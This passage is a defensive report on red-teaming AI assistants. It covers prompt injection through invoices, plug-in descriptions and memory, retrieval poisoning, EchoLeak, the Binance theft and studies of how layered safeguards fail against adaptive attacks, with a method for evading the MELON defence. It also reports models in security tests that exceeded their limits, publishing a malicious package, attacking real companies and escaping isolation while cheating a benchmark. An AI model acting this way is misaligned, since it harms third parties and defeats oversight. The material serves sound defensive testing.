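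The published rates are even lower because they count only attempts in which the model also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the test for concealment. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The higher rates, which ignore concealment, should matter more to a bank because it loses the same amount whether or not the assistant mentions the refund. Concealment affects how long an attack could continue before anyone noticed.

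More capable models were not reliably safer. ASR correlated only weakly with scores on a science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). Differences between developers were clearer, which suggests that how a company trains its models affects their safety more than their general ability does. Meta trained SecAlign-70B to resist prompt injection, but it was still among the generally weaker open-weight models, so such training does not guarantee a strong result.

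The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who only uses attacks that worked on a weak model may therefore miss those that would work on a strong one. The most adaptable template presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, and with only small changes in wording it succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

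These competitions favored attackers in some ways. In the later one, participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, whereas a real merchant would have to guess. But each attack had to work within a single turn. The success rates are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed, and participants did not divide their efforts evenly between models. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red can also make far more attempts than people.

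### False documents and lasting memories

An attacker can also poison a retrieval store without including any instructions. Suppose someone adds a page with a false phone number for reporting fraud to the bank's help documents. The assistant retrieves the page and repeats the number, as the bank designed it to. A filter that searches for instructions won't flag the page.

This takes less material than poisoning training data, because the attacker only has to get one passage into the few that the search returns, without changing the weights. Testers can measure the risk by adding a harmless false fact, asking about it in many ways, and recording how often the search returns it and how often the assistant repeats it. They should also try adding the document with an ordinary employee's or merchant's account. If the bank accepts it without review, better ranking will not fix the underlying problem.

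An injection can persist through the assistant's memory. The merchant's invoice might contain an instruction to remember that this customer wants her statements sent to a new address. The assistant saves a note, which remains even if the invoice is deleted, and takes the harmful action weeks later in a conversation that doesn't mention the invoice.

To test for this, a tester has the assistant read a planted document, deletes the document, and starts a new conversation. The bank can reduce the risk by recording where each memory came from, letting customers see and remove their own, and never using a memory as authority for a payment. If the assistant summarises old conversations, the summary must keep each source label. Otherwise the assistant could later mistake a merchant's sentence for something the customer wrote.

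### Tampered files and plug-ins

A supply-chain attack reaches the bank through software or model files from an outside source. To avoid model files that run hidden code, operators should prefer formats that store only numbers and settings. They should also check the file's digital signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the developer's signing key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The model may still be unsafe, because the developer may have signed it without knowing that someone had planted a backdoor during training.

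Plug-ins, which give an assistant extra tools, can carry prompt injections in their descriptions. The model reads a plug-in's description to learn when to use it, so a malicious description can influence the model even if it never calls the plug-in. The maker can also change the description after the bank has approved it. Testers should therefore check whether the assistant accepts a changed description automatically, and whether one plug-in can influence how the model uses another.

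Agents that write software can also install harmful packages. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 exploited this weakness. The model found that a fictional company's setup instructions named a package missing from PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, and it published a malicious package under that name. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

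A red team can test for the same weakness safely by putting a harmless package in a private registry and naming it in a document. If the agent installs the package without checking it against an approved list, an outsider who can edit that document can probably run code on the agent's machine.

### Resource exhaustion

Some attackers want to slow a service down or run up its bill. They may send very long messages, or plant a document that directs an agent to open one file after another. Agents are particularly exposed because the model usually reads the whole history again at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model has read

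*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens after *n* steps. At 2,000 tokens per step, ten steps come to 110,000 tokens and 100 steps to 10.1 million. So ten times as many steps require about 92 times as much reading, although providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed.

The bank should limit the steps, time and money that one request can use. Testers can plant a chain of documents that refer to one another and check that the limit stops the agent, that other customers still get quick answers, and that the agent does not leave a payment half finished. They should also run the longest legitimate task they can find, since a limit that is too strict will interrupt it.

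### EchoLeak and the Binance theft

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee one email containing hidden instructions, and the employee did not have to open it. If she later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email and place confidential information in the web address of an image, which her browser would then load.

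Microsoft had safeguards against this, including a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers bypassed each one. They worded the email as if it were meant for a person, so the filter did not recognise it as an attack on an AI system. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that the merchant's attack can work on a real product, but it does not show that criminals had used it.

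SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* reports a similar flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps people manage their cloud systems. The security company Tenable used indirect injection against it. Logs often record text that strangers sent to a server, though administrators may think of them as their own data.

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The theft involved an internal AI tool, but the attackers began with conventional methods. Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that in June an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they persuaded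 one of them to download a "coding test" for a fake job, and the download infected his computer too.

Constantin (2026) recounts in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that on October 20 the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. By November 3, around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

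In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal said that no other step in the attack required a model. He also said a deployment permission was too broad. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may not have needed to deceive the AI tool, and prompt injection is only one possible explanation. A better-trained model would not necessarily have stopped someone who appeared to be an authorised employee.

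The bank should therefore test its internal assistants against an attacker who has taken over a staff laptop. The tester signs in as an employee with few permissions and asks the assistant to read or change something the employee cannot access directly. If the request succeeds, the assistant is using its own broader permissions instead of the employee's.

### Test environments that reached real systems

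A red team that gives an agent hacking tools creates a risky deployment of its own. In 2026, models from several developers entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found four incidents. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Meta disclosed a case in August, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error.

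In Anthropic's and Google's cases, an outside company called Irregular built the tests. The models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected by mistake. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope. One fictional company had the same name as a real website, and when Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target, it attacked the real company instead.

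Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular adds that its scenario's instructions included the target's internal addresses. These gave the models a starting point but did not stop them from going elsewhere.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It withdrew that judgment in a later assessment, after researchers had reread the models' reasoning and restarted the runs with altered evidence. The researchers concluded that the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

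In a simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their results may therefore not predict what they would do on the real internet.

Gemini reportedly stopped once it identified the companies as real. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped, but it continued the attack in most reruns. A single case of a model stopping is therefore weak evidence that it would stop again.

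Disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it is not a complete solution. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it too.

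Testers should therefore enforce the boundary in the network and also explain it in the prompt. Before each run, they can try to reach an outside address from every machine the agent will use. They can give fictional companies domain names ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet. They should also confirm that the agent can complete the task within the boundary, since several models began looking elsewhere when they could not reach their intended target.

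Reading logs afterwards is too slow, and random checks are unlikely to find much. According to Irregular, such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, reading 1,000 complete logs would give less than a 10% chance of finding one. Ordinary alarms don't help much either, because the agent is supposed to be attacking something. A monitor should instead compare every destination with the list of permitted systems and stop the run at the first mismatch. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would catch this behaviour reliably, but a monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

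The bank's tests need the same care even if the assistant has no hacking tools. A copy of the assistant may still have a working password for the payment service or a list of real email addresses. Before planting the first invoice, the testers should send a one-cent refund from the copy and confirm that it doesn't reach the live system.

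## Attacks and defences that span several layers

In engineering, defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. For example, a merchant who plants an instruction in an invoice may have to get past a passage filter, the model's training and a refund check before the bank pays him. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear plants, which have monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors, and notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without saying what a layer is worth.

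### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if an attack that passes the first layer also passes each of the others half the time, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. That is 25 times as high, even though each layer may still miss only 10% when tested alone.

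If F₁ means that the first layer misses the attack, F₂ that the second does, and so on, the general rule is

P(all *n* layers fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₙ | F₁, …, Fₙ₋₁).

The bar means "given that", so every factor after the first applies only to attacks that have passed the earlier layers. In the special case of independence, those attacks are no harder to catch than any others.

For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint rate using the correlation ρ between their failures:

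*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In the example, the first two layers both miss 5% of attacks instead of 1%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

Layers can fail together without sharing any flaw, because some attacks are harder to catch. Suppose one attack in ten is in a language that no layer handles well, and these attacks pass each layer 55% of the time. The rest pass each layer 5% of the time, so each layer misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, 1.7% of all attacks now get past all three.

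An attacker who notices which kind of attack works will send only that kind. His success rate then rises to 0.55³, or about 17%, although no layer has changed. The 10% figure was correct only for the testers' mix of attacks.

### How often safeguards fail together

This problem predates language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task. Programs written by different AI models show the same pattern. In one study of 12 models, taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

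Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards that approve or block an agent's actions fail together. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. The second judge therefore missed about half of what the first had missed. Using a judge from another company did not help much, since a DeepSeek model tended to fail on the same actions as the others.

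Pairing one of the judges with a layer of 174 fixed rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. This supports combining different kinds of safeguard, as the bank does when ordinary code checks a refund requested by a model.

This result is limited, however, because the 1.3% represents only seven actions, and Yang reports finding no correlation rather than proving independence. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and other subjects that the rules did not cover. Nobody was adapting attacks to the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether an agent's layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

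### The STACK study

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tested defences against an attacker who does adapt. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, guarded an open model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier for incoming requests and another for replies. They compared several classifiers and set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. Most products could not tolerate that rate, so this favoured the defenders.

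The best classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, prompted with a few examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, which Google built from the same model specifically for this job. The researchers then attacked the best pipeline using ClearHarm, a set of requests chosen to have no plausible innocent use. The ASR here is the share of requests for which at least one attempt produced a reply that a judge model gave the highest harm rating.

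| Attack | ASR on ClearHarm |
|---|---|
| Strongest standard attack | 0% |
| Attack built for this pipeline | 71% |
| Attack prepared on a substitute pipeline | 33% |

The attack built for the pipeline targeted its components separately. A developer who ran only the standard attack would have seen a perfect score and had no warning of the 71% result.

The 33% result suggests that an attacker can prepare without practising on the real target. However, to save time, the researchers chose among the prepared attacks by testing them on the target's individual components. An attacker without that access might do worse.

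The classifiers still provided some protection, because even the 71% was below the standard attack's success rate on the unguarded model.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to reveal which component blocked a request, because an attacker who knows this can work on the components one at a time. Similarly, a lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can hear when each dial is right needs at most 30 tries. Developers can make a classifier's refusals look like the model's own. They can also run every stage even after an early one has flagged the request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage flagged it.

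The researchers recommend keeping safeguard models and any closely related models private, so that attacks developed on other models are less effective against them. Developers should not release them as open models or offer them as a separate moderation service. Training the safeguards on private data, or starting from an unpublished model, also makes them less similar to any model an attacker could practise on.

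Hiding the source of a refusal disadvantages honest users, as the backlash over Fable 5's silently weakened answers showed. But a notice that a classifier has intervened gives attackers the same information.

The percentages are not estimates of the risk to a commercial service, because the guarded model was small and its classifiers were even smaller. The classifiers also checked each reply only after it was complete, whereas many products screen replies as the model writes them. The researchers say their transferred attack would not work against that kind of screening. But they found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, so the general weakness is not limited to small open models.

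### How layers raise the cost of an attack

A safeguard that skilled attackers eventually beat may still stop people with less time or skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

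AISI links this kind of progress to additional layers, including safety training and live monitoring, and to developers' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. The comparison cannot show how much each contributed. AISI had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces them against the best-defended systems, which makes the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak a less reassuring measure of a system's defences.

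In July 2026 FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets the minimum a leading model should withstand. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. To meet the standard, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass harm.

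The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of the techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
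| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between models. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. They recommend that other developers monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity, as well as filtering its inputs and outputs. This advice is reasonable, but the test did not isolate the effect of layering, because the companies also train their models differently and the researchers did not switch any layers off.

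The standard covers only attacks that stay fixed during the test, so it excludes the kind that broke the STACK pipeline, which had looked perfect against a conventional attack. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that a model lacks protection against attacks other developers already stop. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

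### Testing each layer and the whole system

Testing one layer at a time helps the bank find faults, while testing the whole assistant helps it estimate its risk. Neither result can be computed from the other, as three imaginary versions of the bank's assistant show:

| Version | Miss rate of each layer alone | Attacks that pass all three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.1% |
| B | 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.5% |
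| C | 2.5%, 100%, 100% | 2.5% |

Versions A and B have identical layers by the usual measure, but their risks are very different. On a fixed set of attacks, three layers that each miss 10% could together miss between 0% and 10%. Versions B and C are equally risky on these attacks, but two of C's layers do nothing. The bank would not learn this from the whole-system result, and might discover it only after replacing the one layer that worked.

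Alotaibi and Ahmed found that real layers can also change one another's behaviour. They put seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a guard model, blocked almost everything, so they also tested the other six without it. The best of the six let through 64.7% of attacks. When they attacked each safeguard separately, 47.3% of the requests got past all six, which gave the expected success rate against the combination. The actual rate was 57.3%, so combining the safeguards produced less than half of the expected improvement over the best single one.

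The side effects were also worse than the separate tests suggested. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model generates its reply, so later safeguards receive different input than they did in their own tests.

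Even the result for a single layer depended on the attack method. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another, although the second method used about a thirtieth as many tries. These experiments used single messages and two small models, so the exact differences may not apply to the bank's assistant.

For the layer tests, the bank's testers should send the same planted invoices directly to each safeguard and record which ones it misses. The overlap between these misses shows whether a new safeguard would catch anything the others miss. In Yang's experiment, extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a set of three judges had let through.

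In the whole-system test, the attackers should target the assistant with every safeguard on and adapt their approach as they learn. One group could see which safeguard blocked each attempt, while another sees only what a merchant or customer would see. If the first group does much better, hiding that information is worth the effort. The testers should also send ordinary refund requests through the same system and count how many are refused.

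Rare failures take many attempts to measure, so the bank may be tempted to skip this test and multiply the layer results instead. To support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of attacks succeed, the testers need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success, and the claim covers only the kinds of attack they tried.

Testers also need to decide how to count cases that a safeguard refers to a person. Five of Yang's conclusions depended on whether a referral counted as a catch. If the bank sends doubtful refunds to its staff, the test should include those staff, working at their normal pace, because a referral doesn't prevent a fraudulent refund if a tired employee approves it.

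The result of a whole-system test applies only to the version the testers attacked. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since the safeguards may differ. If a bank's website and phone app use the same model with different filters, each needs its own whole-system test.

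## Rule-based baselines compared with adversarial testing

The bank cannot hire a red team every time its supplier updates the model, so most of its tests will be ones a computer can repeat. Such a test is a rule-based baseline if the testers fix its prompts, detection rules or scoring rules in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to how the system behaves. The two can give very different results on the same system, as in the STACK study (0% and 71%).

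### Three uses of fixed rules

Suppose a bookshop's assistant must not give away the endings of new novels, and the shop tests it with a fixed list of attack prompts. The test misses a weakness if the assistant refuses every prompt on the list but reveals an ending to a reader who asks for a crossword about the last chapter. It raises a false alarm if a prompt asks how *Hamlet* ends and the test counts the answer as a failure, because the shop only objects to giving away the endings of new novels.

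The shop could also use a keyword filter, either to block messages or to search its logs for attacks. A filter for the word "ending" blocks a customer who asks whether the sale is ending on Friday, but lets through a reader who asks which characters are still alive on the last page. If the shop adds "last page" to the filter, it will also block customers who report that their copy is missing its last page.

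Fixed rules can also score the replies. The simplest scorer counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and otherwise as a successful attack. Early jailbreak researchers often used this method because it takes almost no resources. It wrongly reports a successful attack when the assistant refuses without using a listed phrase, as in "That would spoil it! Shall we talk about the first chapter?" If the assistant answers, "I'm sorry, I can't tell you that the gardener is her brother," the scorer counts a refusal even though the reply reveals the secret.

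*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a real reply of this second kind. A chatbot had to keep one database table secret from users. On an attacker's 614th attempt, it replied that the request was not permitted and then listed the table's contents, including the secret.

These errors can badly distort an attack's success rate when real successes are rare. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the scorer misses five of them but wrongly flags 50 polite changes of subject, the tester will report 65 successes instead of 20. Confused replies can also be wrongly flagged. Most of Claude v1.3's replies to requests in the ROT13 cipher were neither refusals nor answers, and a phrase scorer would have counted many of them as successes.

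Looking for agreement instead of refusal doesn't solve the problem, because a reply can begin "Sure, here is" and contain nothing harmful. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, Franco (2026) warns that a single judge model often counts such replies as successful attacks too. For one attack method on Opus 4.8, a stricter panel of five models confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the first judge had flagged.

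Fixed rules work better when they check for an outcome rather than particular wording. On Crucible, the platform that Mulla and colleagues studied, an attack succeeds when the attacker obtains a secret string. The bookshop could invent a novel, tell the assistant how it ends, and search the replies for the killer's name. An exact search would still miss a reply that spelled the name backwards.

### What a low score on a fixed list proves

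The argument against relying on a fixed list of attacks has three premises:

1. If an attack on the list succeeds, the system has a weakness.
2. If an attack on the list fails, the tester has learned only that this attack failed.
3. Attackers choose new inputs after seeing how the defence responds.

It follows that a low ASR on a fixed list cannot set an upper limit on the risk from an adaptive attacker. In symbols, let p(*x*) be the chance that input *x* works, *L* the inputs on the list and *A* all the inputs that an attacker could send. Because *L* is part of *A*,

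max p(*x*) over *L* ≤ max p(*x*) over *A*.

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks measures how well those attacks work, but an adaptive attacker can search for stronger ones that aren't on the list. The test result is therefore a lower bound on the risk and doesn't provide an upper bound.

The first premise holds if the scorer was right and the reply broke a rule that the operator cares about. A single success disproves any claim that the system always refuses, but it doesn't show how often the attack will work again. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time on a second try.

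The second premise is too strong. If the bookshop draws its list at random from the prompts that people share online, and the model's developer has not trained on those prompts, a low ASR is good evidence about other prompts from the same source but weak evidence about a new kind of attack. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 100 for resisting published jailbreaks from a standard benchmark. In Franco's study, an adaptive search jailbroke the same model on 8.52% of harmful requests. Ubicloud's test did not reveal this weakness, though the two tests used different requests and judges.

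Whether the third premise holds depends on the threat model. A merchant who plants a sentence in one invoice may never learn what the bank's assistant did with it. A customer can see each reply and try again, and someone who has downloaded an open model can practise for months unnoticed. Many attackers copy prompts from websites, and a fixed list represents them fairly well, though it may miss prompts that adaptive attackers have only recently discovered and posted.

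With these qualifications, the conclusion is sound for language models, because a model that refuses one wording may not refuse another. Ordinary code is more predictable. If the bank's refund software compares every amount with the limit, reading the code and testing a few amounts just above and below the limit can justify a claim about all amounts.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

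In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Earlier evaluations had mostly used stored attack prompts or general search methods with small budgets. Like TAP, the new attacks all worked in a loop, using the most promising inputs from one round to write inputs for the next.

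The researchers ran this loop in four ways: with gradients, as GCG does; with reinforcement learning, which also updates the attacking model's weights; with an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the best candidates; and with a contest among more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

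| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt with special delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | Every case tested |
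| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text with a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

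The success rate of AgentDojo's stored attacks had been as low as 1% against the two prompting defences at the top of the table and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The adaptive test used the same benchmark, so the difference came from the attacks.

MELON shows why attackers benefit from seeing a defence before choosing an attack. It records the tool calls the model makes while doing the user's task, then runs the model again, telling it only to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same call both times, a planted instruction probably caused it. An attacker who knows this can plant an instruction that tells the model not to make the harmful call when summarising. The call then appears only in the first run, so MELON finds no match. A defender could add a check for such exceptions, but the attacker could then adapt to that check.

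The adaptive attackers also had larger budgets, and in the filter tests they saw each filter's confidence score, which a real service would normally hide. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of adapting from the effects of effort and information. The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences. They tested each defence mostly in isolation. The results do refute the original claims of near-complete protection against attackers of this strength.

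People did even better than the automated search. The contest's participants collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of scenarios where the search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares the combined best efforts of hundreds of people with one algorithm, so it does not show that a typical tester would beat the search. Automated attackers have also improved since 2025. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported that an automated system at Anthropic had beaten human participants in nearly all of a set of such tests and found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours.

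### Were the comparisons fair?

A fair comparison of testing methods gives each one the same budget and the same judge. Franco's study compares attacks that follow fixed templates with attacks that adapt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares its own system, which learns from the target's replies, with four other methods on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges, comparing people who used automation with people who typed their attacks.

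| Study | Result | Budget | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | On Opus 4.8, fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts and tree search in 8.52% | Unequal: one message per template attempt, up to about two dozen per search | The same panel of five models |
| Wei, Chen and colleagues | The learning system found 47 weaknesses, an existing automated attacker 23, templates 18, three experts 12 and random prompts 5 | Equal numbers of queries | The same scoring rules, with expert validation |
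| Mulla and colleagues | Users solved 69.5% of challenges with automation and 47.6% by hand | Very unequal: an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one | The same: the user had to obtain the secret |

In Franco's results, the search succeeded on 8.5% of requests, at least eight times the rate for the six templates. The templates were each tried once on 7,826 requests and produced 80 successes, so they succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests. The difference appears fiftyfold when a single template attempt is compared with a whole search, which could send many messages. Most successful searches needed only one or two rounds of revision. On Fable 5, the templates succeeded on at most 0.2% of requests and the search on 5.0%.

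In a third method, a model rewrote each request once to make it persuasive, without seeing any of the target's replies. This succeeded on only 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 but on 7.63% of those to Fable 5.1, close to the 8.75% that tree search achieved on the same model. Newly written prompts can therefore beat fixed templates even when they are not adapted to the target.

Wei, Chen and colleagues had the most evenly matched query budgets, but a human expert is limited mainly by thinking time, while a program can send 120 prompts a minute. Their rules also counted some mild failures. For example, a reply with invented but realistic personal details could count as "data exfiltration" even if the model had not leaked anything. The learning system had a further advantage because its own detector guided the search towards the kinds of replies it flags. Experts then validated the findings, which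 reduces this problem but doesn't recover the cases that the detector missed.

That study's other results favour fixed rules more than its headline result does. A stripped-down version of the system that used only pattern matching, with no language model, found 22 weaknesses, almost as many as the existing automated attacker. Its detector was slightly more accurate than the full system's (92% compared with 89%). But all 22 weaknesses fell into three of the six categories tested. The full system also missed categories when the researchers stopped requiring it to cover all six. It still found 44 weaknesses, but in only two categories, which a buyer comparing only the totals would hardly have noticed.

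On Crucible, the researchers' labelling of sessions contributed to the difference in effort. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models for the rest. People who gave up after three tries therefore counted as manual failures. Users also chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may have been more skilled, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But people tend to automate the challenges they cannot solve by hand, which would understate it.

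Automated attacks also aren't necessarily adaptive. A script can work through a fixed list of words regardless of the model's replies, while a person usually reads each reply before trying again. The Crucible results are better evidence for persistence than for adaptive attacks. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because the easier challenges didn't need automation.

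For the bank, the fairest comparison would give each method the same budget. Hundreds of automated attempts may cost less than an hour of an expert's time, and a fraudster can take advantage of that too.

### What fixed tests do well

A fixed test takes few resources to run, and anyone can repeat it. It is particularly useful for catching regressions, which are faults that appear or return after a change. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a product's behaviour can change when the supplier releases a new model or someone edits the documents it searches, even if the product's code stays the same. A test that used to pass may therefore start failing.

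Suppose the bank keeps 300 old attacks and runs each one five times after every update, which costs $30 at two cents a message. Four of the attacks work at least once before an update, and 19 do afterwards. The testers can rerun the newly successful attacks on both versions to rule out chance, then look for what they have in common. A red team that invented new attacks each month could not easily tell whether a rise in successful attacks came from a weaker assistant or better testers.

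A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows what can happen without such a check. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that in May 2026 the model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on every request. The prompt is written as if the model were in a developer's test mode, and the researchers estimate that an attacker would need about 15 minutes to use it. They also devised two attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

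If DeepSeek had included that one public prompt in a regression test, it could have found the weakness before release. DeepSeek cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

The case also shows how much a fixed test's score depends on which prompts are on its list. Ubicloud gave V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting published jailbreaks. The same model would have scored 100 on a list of direct requests and zero on a list containing only the old V3.2 jailbreak.

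### Tools between the two extremes

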